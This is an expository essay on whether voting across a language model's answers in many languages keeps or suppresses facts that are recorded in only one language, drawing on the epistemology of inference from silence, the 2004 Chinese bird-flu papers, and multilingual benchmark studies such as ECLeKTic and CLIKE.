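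If the model can recall the fact in only one language, the correct answer gets one vote and ties with the wrong answers even when they all differ. It wins a plurality only if the model leaves the answers in the other eleven languages blank.

Querying the model only in the two languages in which it recalls the fact would give the right answer every time. This case is an extreme example of a trade-off in adding voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a larger group can outvote more individual errors, but weaker new members lower its average competence. A developer who knew which languages to trust could use only those or give them more weight. A developer who didn't know might leave out the one language in which the model recalls the answer.

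### "If that were true, I would have heard"

Sometimes an answer found in one language has no rival in the others, or a search in them finds no page that mentions the fact. Whether this silence counts against the answer depends on what sources in those languages normally report.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied reasoning of the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". In an essay in the Illinois Times, he writes that someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely conclude that it is still standing. But he also describes a friend who used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. It had fallen, but the news had given the decline little attention.

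Goldberg argues that an inference from silence depends on *coverage*, the probability that a body of text would report a fact if the fact were true. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists his five conditions for knowledge based on such an inference. Some source must be disposed to report on such matters, and it must reliably uncover and publish them. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The person must not have come across one, and must be in a position to receive it if it existed.

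English text does not meet the condition of reliable publication for the dubbing question. A language model can also fail the last condition if it leaves the answer blank because retrieval failed. The blank is then weak evidence of what people have written in English.

Defenders of such inferences restrict them to certain cases. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, defend the unpopular slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but only for a source that supplies evidence for a high proportion of the truths in some area and rarely for falsehoods. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, excludes minor and esoteric matters. If a video claimed that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, roughly 900 years before the accepted date, Levy could not dismiss it merely because he had heard of no change in expert opinion, since the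 news media might well not report one. Most single-language facts are esoteric in this sense to people who do not speak the language.

### How much one silence is worth

Bayes' rule turns coverage into a number. Let *r* be the probability that a source would report a fact if it were true, and suppose that the source never reports it if it is false. When the fact is true, the source is silent with probability 1 − *r*. When it is false, the source is silent with probability 1. Therefore

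$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{silence})} = (1-r) \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

so a single silence multiplies the odds in favour of the fact by 1 − *r*, and *m* independent silences multiply them by $(1-r)^m$. The table starts from even odds, a probability of 50%.

| Coverage | One silent source | Eleven independent silent sources |
|---|---|---|
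| *r* = 0.9 | odds × 0.1, probability 9% | odds × 0.00000000001, probability almost zero |
| *r* = 0.02 | odds × 0.98, probability 49.5% | odds × 0.80, probability 44% |

When coverage is high, one silent source is enough to make the claim unlikely, but at 2% coverage it takes 35 independent silent sources to halve the odds. If a German page had raised the probability to 90%, eleven such silent sources would lower it only to about 88%.

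A rule that requires a majority of all the languages consulted counts every missing answer against a claim, even when a report in that language was never likely. A rule that counts only the languages with an answer makes the opposite mistake, because it ignores missing answers even where a report was likely. If a single Finnish page reported that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, the absence of any French report would be very strong evidence against the claim.

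Real values of *r* are hard to find, but Wikipedia offers a rough guide. Hecht and Gergle found that in 2009 the English edition covered only about half of the concepts in the German edition. If that share applies to a randomly chosen topic from German Wikipedia, the absence of an English article should roughly halve the odds that the topic is genuine. Coverage of one detail within an article, such as who usually dubs an actor into German, is presumably much lower.

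The formula makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that the source never reports falsehoods. If it would report a false claim with probability *f*, its silence multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*) instead. If a gossip site is as likely to print a false rumour as a true one, its leaving a rumour out is not evidence either way.

The other assumption is that the silences are independent. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that news often travels along a chain, with national agencies relying on global ones. Suppose ten languages receive foreign news only through an English-language agency. If the agency misses a story, all ten will miss it too. With *r* = 0.9 for the agency, the eleven silences together multiply the odds by 0.1, the same as the agency's silence alone. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence by a factor of ten billion.

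Coverage may also be low because of who would be making the report. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes a hypothetical case involving Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker says that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The co-worker is right, but racial injustice has kept the story from reaching Jim. Jim could still rely on the same newspaper to find out whether a baseball team has moved. A developer who estimated *r* from a language's general news coverage could make the same mistake about a community that reporters seldom visit or believe.

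### Bird flu in Chinese pigs

A case from 2004 is harder for the argument from silence. Data on bird flu languished in Chinese journals while the H5N1 strain was spreading through southeast Asia, as Cyranoski (2004) reported at the time in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) uses the case as an example of what English-speaking institutions can miss.

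In January 2004, researchers including the virologist Chen Hualan reported in a Chinese-language journal that H5N1 had infected pigs in southeast China the year before. A second paper in May reported similar results from pigs tested elsewhere in 2001 and 2003. Human flu viruses also infect pigs, so the bird virus could exchange genes with one of them and become more infectious to people. In the abstract of the January paper, the researchers called for urgent attention to pandemic preparedness. Neither the World Health Organization nor the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization knew of the results when they were published. The results became widely known only when Chen presented them at a symposium in Beijing on 20 August. Both organisations then hurried to have the papers translated.

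Whether English sources cover a fact depends on where it is first published as well as on its importance. They were likely to report an outbreak among people in Vietnam but much less likely to report a finding from a Chinese veterinary journal. Someone following the outbreak in English that July would still have had good reason to think that coverage was high. International agencies were watching the virus closely, and by late August Vietnam and Thailand had reported 37 human infections and 26 deaths. A reader could naturally, but wrongly, have inferred that pigs had not caught the virus because the World Health Organization had not announced it.

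The case poses a problem for Levy's conclusion that coverage works "when and where it really matters". His argument concerns what lay people may believe when they can rely on experts to learn of important evidence. Here the evidence was important, but many of the relevant experts had not seen it. A filter that required confirmation in a second language would have excluded the finding for seven months, while a plurality vote among the languages that had a report would have kept it.

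None of this proves that the finding was correct. After the news broke, China's agriculture ministry said that tests that year on more than 1.1 million samples of poultry and "some samples of pigs" had found no H5N1. Officials added that Hong Kong's routine tests of imported pigs had found none either. Negative tests are better evidence than an absence of articles, because someone had to look for the virus. But most of the ministry's samples came from poultry, and tests in 2004 could not rule out infections in 2001 or 2003.

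The number of pigs tested matters for the same reason as coverage. If one pig in a thousand carried the virus, a laboratory that tested 100 at random with a perfect test would find no infected pig about 90% of the time. The two international organisations said they could not yet judge the significance of the findings and waited for the translation, which was more sensible than accepting or dismissing the report.

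Evidence from conservation science suggests that language often keeps researchers from finding relevant work. Amano and colleagues searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents from 2014 on biodiversity and conservation. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6% were not in English. In a sample of the Spanish documents, 48% had neither a title nor an abstract in English. The figure for a Japanese sample was 35%. The search included theses and reports as well as journal articles, so the documents varied in quality. Some of the findings may also have appeared elsewhere in English, so the figures do not give *r* directly.

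An English search can miss a paper even when the paper has an English title. Amano had published six peer-reviewed papers in Japanese, all with English titles. Searching Google Scholar for the English titles missed four of them, while searching for the Japanese titles found all six. In Goldberg's terms, the reports existed, but an English-speaking reader was not in a position to receive them.

Important assessments can miss such work. Amano and colleagues cite the fairy pitta, a bird of conservation concern. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's global assessment did not use the latest population estimates for Taiwan, which were available only in traditional Chinese. Kelsey Hannah compared citations of 500 peer-reviewed papers on endangered species in English and 16 other languages. The University of Queensland's *Language a barrier in biodiversity work* (2025) reports that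 researchers often overlooked the non-English papers. Japanese research on the Oriental stork, which is endangered in several countries, had no citations in any other language.

Whether a study appears in English can also depend on its result. Amano and colleagues warn that English-language journals may contain too many positive or statistically significant results, because researchers are more likely to publish these in prominent English journals. A lack of English reports that a treatment failed is therefore weaker evidence than a lack of English reports that it worked.

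### Whether the number of believers matters

Two papers reported the pig infections, but Chen co-wrote both. The second paper added some evidence because it reported on different pigs, but less than a paper from an unconnected laboratory would have, since an error in the group's methods could have affected both. Philosophers disagree about how to count opinions that depend on one another in this way.

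Barnett's *Belief Dependence* introduces the problem with a student who cheats in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Beth and Chad have written one answer and Anna the opposite. The two-to-one majority favours Beth and Chad's answer, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case Chad's answer seems to add nothing.

Most philosophers writing about disagreement have accepted this. They are divided over whether people should move towards the view of an equally reliable person who disagrees with them. But according to Lo Guercio (2016), in *Desacuerdo entre pares y dependencia epistémica*, both camps agree that further opponents make no difference if they depend on one already taken into account. Thomas Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Alvin Goldman (not the Goldman behind ECLeKTic) also argued in *Experts* (2001)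 that a novice should not choose between disagreeing experts by counting them.

If Chad would copy Beth's answer whatever she wrote, he is certain to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement doesn't change the odds that she is right. The same is true of a hundred more students who copy her without thinking.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that his examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. In Barnett's account, she distinguishes people who depend on a source *autonomously*, checking that it is reliable and that its answer makes sense, from people who parrot it. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or had good reason to think her reliable, his agreement adds support. If he only parroted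 her, he formed his belief irrationally and was never Anna's or Beth's equal as a thinker. His answer lacks weight for that reason, so Lackey sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Lackey is surely right about checking. If Chad never rejects a correct answer and notices a wrong one with probability *x*, his agreement multiplies the odds that Beth is right by 1/(1 − *x*). A careless check with *x* = 0.2 multiplies them by 1.25, while a careful one with *x* = 0.9 multiplies them by 10. This closely resembles the formula for silence, because Chad's failure to object is informative only to the extent that he would have objected to a mistake. Likewise, a translated encyclopedia article can add evidence to the original if the translator checks its claims against other sources.

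Barnett replies that checking does not make dependence irrelevant. He first distinguishes being equally rational from being equally accurate. A student who blindly copies Beth is less rational than she is but just as accurate. If being someone's equal means being equally accurate, Lackey cannot exclude the student as Beth's inferior, and she needs some rule about dependence to explain why his answer adds nothing.

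He then gives a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone has equally good evidence for their own method. Dawn judges one chicken female, and the millions judge it male. If the millions had judged independently, the chicken would almost certainly be male. But they all used the same method on the same chicken, so if nobody ever misapplies either method, the probability that it is male is about 50%.

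The chicken-sexers share a method but do not copy one another's beliefs, so the case does not directly refute Lackey's claim about people who rely on a peer. It does show that a head count can mislead even when every voter is rational and reliable. It is also the closer analogy for a filter, because a model's answers in different languages are not copied from one another but may come from the same method of guessing.

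Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if an observer who learned one could predict the other with certainty. If an observer could have predicted that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's. This applies to harmless agreement too. Twenty mathematicians will all say that seven times eight is 56, and asking more than one adds nothing because the first was already certain to be right.

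In the invented vote on Brad Pitt's German voice, Lehmann won with five votes. If a developer who had seen one of those answers could have predicted the other four, Lehmann's five votes count as one under Barnett's account. By the same test, Christian Brückner's two votes may also count as one. Meister would then be tied with both, and the choice would depend on whether German text or a guess at a famous name is the better source on who dubs films into German.

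## Why a model's answers in different languages are not independent

A language model's answers to the same question in twelve languages are much less independent than answers from people in twelve countries. The people have read different books and talked to different neighbours, so one person's answer often does not predict another's. The model's answers all come from the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and most of the text it learns from is in a few large languages.

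### Unequal training text

Many developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65% (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, 2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, gives the shares of some smaller languages in an earlier 2026 crawl.

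| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

At these rates the archive holds roughly 400,000 English pages for every Fijian one. Basque has the same share as Tamil, though it has less than a hundredth as many speakers. ECLeKTic's languages are much better represented. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts eight of them, besides English, above 1% of Common Crawl, and Korean and Hindi between 0.1% and 1%. Javanese, Swahili and Telugu fall below 0.1%.

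The percentages are rough, especially for small languages. Common Crawl counts pages, not words, and assigns each page to the main language detected by a program called CLD2. CLD2 recognises 160 languages, so thousands of others have no figure. *M-GATE* warns that the shares of languages with non-Latin scripts are probably too low. Detection errors can also inflate a small language's share. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language-detection programs, cites French web text that one program labelled Maltese. If a program mislabelled just one English page in 10,000 as Maltese, those pages would outnumber the 0.003% of pages currently counted as Maltese.

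Developers select and filter web text before training, which can make the mix of languages even less balanced. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2. German made up only 0.17%, but that was still 3.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A model can learn a good deal of German from that much text, because every page contains some grammar and vocabulary. It is less likely to learn who dubs Brad Pitt, which only a few pages mention. A model that can write a language but has read few facts in it has to rely on what it learned in other languages, so its Swahili answer about a film star may be its English answer expressed in Swahili.

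Other languages also influence how a model handles English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models also trained on one of eight other languages, 40 models in all. The second language changed how a model related English concepts to one another, and the change was larger than the differences between repeated runs of English-only training. A multilingual model's English answers are therefore not purely a product of English text.

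### English in the middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer revises a long list of numbers, and the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies that same conversion to the numbers in a middle layer, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

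Wendler and colleagues used the lens on Llama 2 while it translated single words, for example from French into Chinese. When the model was given *fleur*, the lens showed no sensible word in the first half of the layers. The English word "flower" became likely around the middle, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They think the middle layers represent concepts in a form partly separate from the words of any language, but closer to English words than to others. They did not conclude that the model translates the input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back.

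In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same lean towards English in longer text from four newer models. They had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. In Mandarin sentences, it appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2 and 41% in Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than grammatical words did. They also pushed sentences towards a topic, such as animals, by adding numbers to the models' internal states. Numbers derived from English sentences worked better than numbers derived from sentences in the output language, which suggests that the lean affects what a model writes.

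Researchers have found that models represent facts such as capital cities in a form largely shared across languages. When they blended a model's internal states for an English and a Dutch question about the same capital, accuracy fell only slightly. But training text repeats such facts in many languages, and a model may store a fact differently if it appears only in a single Hindi article.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested at which layers a model settles on a language and a meaning. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the internal state at one layer from the good run into the bad one. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying from a run that translated into English switched the output to English at about layer 16. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the state at that layer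 transferred the choice of English but not the meaning. The meaning transferred one layer later. On reading-comprehension questions, copying the state of a correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from an unrelated question never did better than chance. The model chose between other output languages only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

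How strongly a model's internal states appear to lean toward English depends on the method used to measure them. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same internal states. The logit lens gave English much more weight than a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. The most multilingual models, such as Apertus, showed little English by either method. "Models think in English" is therefore too strong as a general claim. But a model's answers in different languages can still depend on one another if they pass through shared states, whatever language those states most resemble.

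Sometimes a model's own text shows it working through English on tasks in other languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, and found that they translated tasks into English and planned in English before answering. When the researchers removed the translation tool, agreement across languages fell for the three models that relied on English most, but not for the fourth. The drop appeared only after the researchers matched runs by length, and the uncorrected results pointed the other way. If the correction is sound, some of the agreement came from the English step. Telling the models to reason in the task's own language had almost no effect, because they complied less than 1% of the time.

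### Do wrong answers scatter or coincide?

Shared processing can lead a model to repeat one mistake in many languages. How often this happens depends on why accuracy falls when a question is in a different language from the text that contained the answer. Researchers have offered two explanations.

A model may answer a question correctly in the language in which it learned the fact but wrongly in others, for one of two reasons. One is a knowledge barrier, where the model stored the fact in a form that only a question in the original language can retrieve. In other languages it has to guess, and its most likely answer is wrong. The other is low confidence, where the model can retrieve the fact in any language but gives the right answer a lower probability outside the original one. The right answer is then still the most likely, and the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

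Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, express the difference mathematically. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*.) Let $z_a$ be the model's score for answer *a* in the source language. It gives that answer with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_a}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha z_b}}$$

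where a larger *α* means greater confidence. If the problem is low confidence, another language has the same scores and a smaller *α*. If it is a barrier, the scores themselves differ, and a different answer comes out on top.

Suppose that in Hindi a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and each of nine wrong answers about 1.1% of the time. Halving *α* lowers the probability of the right answer to 50% and raises that of each wrong one to 5.6%. A plurality vote among eleven independent answers with these probabilities picks the right one outright about 93% of the time, so voting corrects most of the errors. But if a barrier gives the 50% probability to the same wrong answer in all eleven other languages, the vote picks that answer about 93% of the time. This is the shared default from the earlier example of two languages against ten, and consulting more languages that share it would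 make the wrong answer win more often.

Piratla and colleagues illustrate the dispute with an ECLeKTic question about when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded. Among the test's languages, only Hindi has an article about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. They argue that if a barrier were the cause, the Hebrew answers could fall anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024, whereas if the model were only unsure, they would cluster around 1992, perhaps within 30 years. They drew a hundred answers and found a cluster centred on the right date.

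For the full test, the researchers asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each question ten times per language. They converted the ECLeKTic answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared the average for the source language with the average for the other eleven. As the number of answers grows, these averages should move closer together if errors are scattered, but stay apart if a barrier separates the languages. They moved closer, and for about 90% of questions the remaining distance was no greater than that between correct answers in different languages. The same was true of about 95% of questions on a version of the MMLU exam that mixes languages within a question. When a model was more confident in the source language, its most common answer there also matched its most common answer in the other language more often, as the low-confidence account predicts.

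This is good evidence against the view that most of a model's knowledge is accessible in only one language, but weaker evidence that voting is safe. The test compares the model's answers with its answer in the source language, not with the truth, so a question counts as free of bias if the model gives the same wrong answer in every language. Errors in different directions can also cancel out in the average over eleven languages. A default answer shared by most of the languages would be less likely to cancel out, so the test is more informative about the errors that do the most damage in a vote.

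Answers can also average close to the truth even when the correct answer would not win a vote. At its usual setting, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. If they followed a bell curve, only about 5% would name the correct year, 1992. Their average would round to 1992, but a plurality vote among eleven answers would usually pick another year or end in a tie. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, it gave the same wrong answer, 1986, every time. Averaging also can't settle a disagreement between names, such as Tobias Meister and Manfred Lehmann.

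Piratla and colleagues also added translations of a question to the prompt and asked for a single answer. With five translations, the share of cases that GPT-5 got right in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. They take the gains as support for the low-confidence account. However, a barrier could produce the same gains if one of the added translations happened to let the model retrieve the fact.

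Another of their experiments suggests that much of the difficulty is recognising names. Keeping names in their original form when translating a question closed 60% to 70% of the gap between languages for two Gemini 2.0 models. But models can sometimes answer correctly despite an unfamiliar spelling. They correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

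Piratla and colleagues expect their findings to hold only for languages with enough training text. For Fijian or Afar, a barrier between languages or missing knowledge is a more likely explanation. Even on ECLeKTic, the unexplained tenth of questions could matter a great deal to a filter. Some may be errors in the test, as they suggest, but where languages do share a wrong default answer, a vote would discard the correct one.

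### What changes with the language of the question

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the quality of a model's answers varies considerably with the language of the question, so the answers are not perfect copies of one another. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without mentioning a culture, and gave them to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages. Another model scored the answers out of five. All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

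To check whether the scoring model scored text higher just for being in English, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi originals were probably worse in substance.

The content changed too. After translating every answer into English, they asked a model to assign each one to Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish culture. The model matched most answers to the culture associated with their original language, but it had no neutral option, so the labels don't measure how much cultural content an answer contained. They also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions. Accuracy varied significantly with the language of the question, but adding different strings of random characters made no significant difference.

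*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models gave dissimilar answers in English and Swahili to more than 55% of its prompts about social concepts. The models may hold different concepts in each language, or they may express one shared concept through each language's habits of phrasing. A vote would have two sources of knowledge only in the first case, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which case applies. For example, a worse Swahili answer to a health question may draw on the same knowledge as the English answer, but less accurately.

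These comparisons mix two things, the language of a question and the culture it concerns. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied them separately by extending BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge built from local people's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores show both effects:

| Language of the question | Questions about the United States | Questions about China |
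|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Asking in Chinese improved the model's answers about life in China, but even in Chinese its answers about the United States were better. Across eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on questions about Iran were about one point lower in Persian. In the original BLEnD results, too, the local language did not always help.

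Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, reached a different conclusion. They had seven models write short texts in 13 languages on topics such as a Chinese person having dinner, and found that English prompts tended to bring out more cultural knowledge. In one example, the English text mentioned Peking duck, while the Arabic one mentioned rice and grilled meat. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. Ying and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, while Zhao and colleagues measured how specific and varied the details were. A model can list famous dishes in English without knowing what people usually eat.

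One of Zhao and colleagues' measures, culture consensus, is the overlap between the things a model mentions in two languages. They treat a high score as a sign of stable cultural knowledge. But a high score could equally come from a stereotype the model repeats in every language, because the measure does not check whether the details are typical of real life.

### Local knowledge that a model does not volunteer

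Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The model had the local knowledge but did not use it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

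They measured this gap in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with seven models. Each question, such as one about a likely first name, offered two answers, usually one American and one local. For example, they compared accuracy on an English question that began "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on a Turkish question that named no country. The difference was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

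The right answers to these questions depend on where the user lives, and language is an imperfect guide to that. A person writing in French may live in Senegal, and an American name is a correct answer for some users. The two-option format also forces most errors in the same direction, so the test can't show whether a model's errors would vary more if it answered freely. The test does show that a model's answer in one language can add an American default to a vote even when the model knows the local answer. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o declined 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, so it would have added nothing to a vote in those cases.

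Naming the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues instead added a fixed set of numbers to the internal state of Gemma 2 9B, which moved its answers towards the local culture while keeping them varied. They found preliminary evidence that one such adjustment works across all the non-English languages they tried, which suggests that the American default has a common cause in those languages.

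No voting rule can recover an answer that the model never gives. If GPT-4o answered "orange" in all twelve languages, the vote would be unanimous, and "green" would receive votes only if the developer added "in Japan" to the question.

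## What voting across languages keeps and what it discards

Diskind and colleagues measured how often a model gives the correct answer in at least one language and how often that answer then wins the vote. They tested facts recorded in only one language's Wikipedia and facts recorded in many. Voting across languages did much better on both kinds than asking once in the user's language, so on average it recovered more single-language facts than it suppressed. Many correct answers still lost the vote, although some were probably lucky guesses.

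### The experiment

The single-language facts came from ECLeKTic, the test that includes the dubbing question. The widely recorded facts came from CLIKE, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions based on the Wikidata database and introduced in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024). Diskind and colleagues used about 18,000 CLIKE questions, in 13 languages, on some 2,000 entities. They describe every fact as present on Wikipedia in all 13 languages, but these totals work out to an average of only nine languages per entity. The standard errors imply about 2,000 questions in English and fewer than 200 in Hindi.

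The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast, all from 2024 or 2025. Working through other languages helped every model, but the detailed results seem to cover only one, which the researchers do not name. Pooling all six would have made the standard errors less than half as large.

The researchers wrote their instructions to the model in the user's own language. To get an answer through Hindi, for example, they told it to translate the question into Hindi, answer it and translate the answer back. The vote combined one answer for each language in the set. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the result matched the reference answer, and a manual check of 100 of these judgements found them correct.

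A model can go wrong at the translation step. When asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, the model misread the name as "Prikon" while working through English and found no information. It correctly named Promotora de Construcciones, S.A. when it worked through Spanish.

### What the vote recovered

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "combined" figure for ECLeKTic uses the minority-aware rule, and the one for CLIKE uses the majority vote.

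| How the model answered | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in the user's language | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| After reasoning in the user's language | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| The same 13 times, combined | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Through English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Through every language, majority vote | 53.4 | 72.3 |
| Through every language, minority-aware rule | 54.0 | not in the table |
| Through a language chosen by reasoning about the fact's origin | 53.1 | 70.4 |
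| The same 13 times, combined | 59.3 | 75.0 |

Diskind and colleagues report in their text that, compared with asking directly, the majority vote gained 15.3 points on ECLeKTic and 17.6 on CLIKE, while the minority-aware rule gained 16.0 and 17.4. Their table implies slightly smaller ECLeKTic gains of 15.0 and 15.6, probably because it seems to include questions asked in the fact's own language, which the transfer score used in the text leaves out.

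The standard errors are about 0.7 points for ECLeKTic and 0.3 for CLIKE, calculated as if every translation of a question were a separate question. ECLeKTic has only 384 facts, each asked in twelve languages, so its standard error understates the uncertainty in its results.

When the researchers told the model which language a fact came from and had it answer through that language alone, it was right 51.0% of the time. Voting across languages was right 53.4% of the time. It should have scored below 51.0% if it mainly replaced correct answers from the source language with wrong ones from other languages.

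An average can still hide losses, because the vote may have discarded some answers that the model got right through the source language while correcting a slightly larger number that it got wrong. The best measure of suppression would be the number of questions that went each way, but Diskind and colleagues do not report it. They also break their results down by the language of the question, not the language of the fact. Their figures therefore show how much a Hindi speaker gains from the vote, but not whether the vote keeps facts recorded only in Hindi as often as facts recorded only in German.

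### How much the other languages added

Some of the gain came from asking many times, which a developer can do in one language. On ECLeKTic, 13 answers in the user's own language, combined with the minority-aware rule, scored 50.6%. Answers through all twelve languages scored 54.0% under the same rule, only 3.4 points more. On CLIKE, using other languages instead of repeating the user's own raised the majority vote's score by 11.1 points. These results make sense if answers through another language help mainly when people have recorded the fact in that language.

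The benefit on ECLeKTic also depended on the user's language. Answering through all twelve languages, rather than repeatedly in the user's own, raised accuracy by 7.5 points for questions in Hindi, 7.6 for Hebrew and 8.0 for Japanese, but lowered it by 3.1 points for English. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall in English may be due to chance. But the gains were larger for users who had received poor answers in their own languages, as in Qin and colleagues' early experiments on mathematics.

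Other languages can help because a model's mistakes overlap less between languages than within one. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on the mythology of ten cultures, with five phrasings of each question in English and usually five in a living language of the culture. Failures on two phrasings had an average correlation of 0.57 within a language and 0.29 between languages. If every pair among *n* votes has correlation *ρ*, the votes carry roughly as much information as

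$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve votes would then be worth about 1.7 independent votes at a correlation of 0.57 and 2.9 at 0.29. The second figure is only a rough guide for a vote in twelve languages, because the study compared English with one other language at a time.

The less correlated votes were also less accurate. Models answered questions about a culture's myths correctly 23% of the time in English but only 19% in that culture's own language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found a similar gap on questions without cultural content, where models did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, including French and Chinese. Adding languages to a filter therefore makes its votes somewhat more independent but somewhat less accurate, and whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the question.

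### Correct answers that lost

Diskind and colleagues also calculated a ceiling, the score a model would get if a question counted as correct whenever any of its answers was right. On CLIKE, the ceiling for the vote across all languages was over 31 points above asking directly, and the vote gained about 18. On ECLeKTic, their table gives the vote a ceiling of about 41 points and a gain of 15. They also report a ceiling of over 44 points and a gain of about 21 for ECLeKTic, but those figures match the method that reasons about a fact's origin 13 times.

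Most of the loss from voting across languages seems to come from the general difficulty of picking the right answer from a list, and from lucky guesses that raise the share of questions with at least one right answer, rather than from discarding knowledge held in a minority of languages. When the model answered 13 times in the user's own language, at least one answer was right 71.6% of the time, but the combined answer was right only 50.6% of the time. That is a gap of 21 points with no other language in the vote. Under the same voting rule, the gap for answers through all twelve languages was about 25 points.

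Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, found a similar gap on science questions. They tested three models with at least 70 billion parameters in 17 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. With Qwen 2.5 72B, answers in four randomly chosen languages included a correct one 70.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% for four answers in English. But voting chose the correct answer only 51.7% of the time across languages and 53.6% in English. Voting across languages was also slightly less accurate than voting in English for the other two models.

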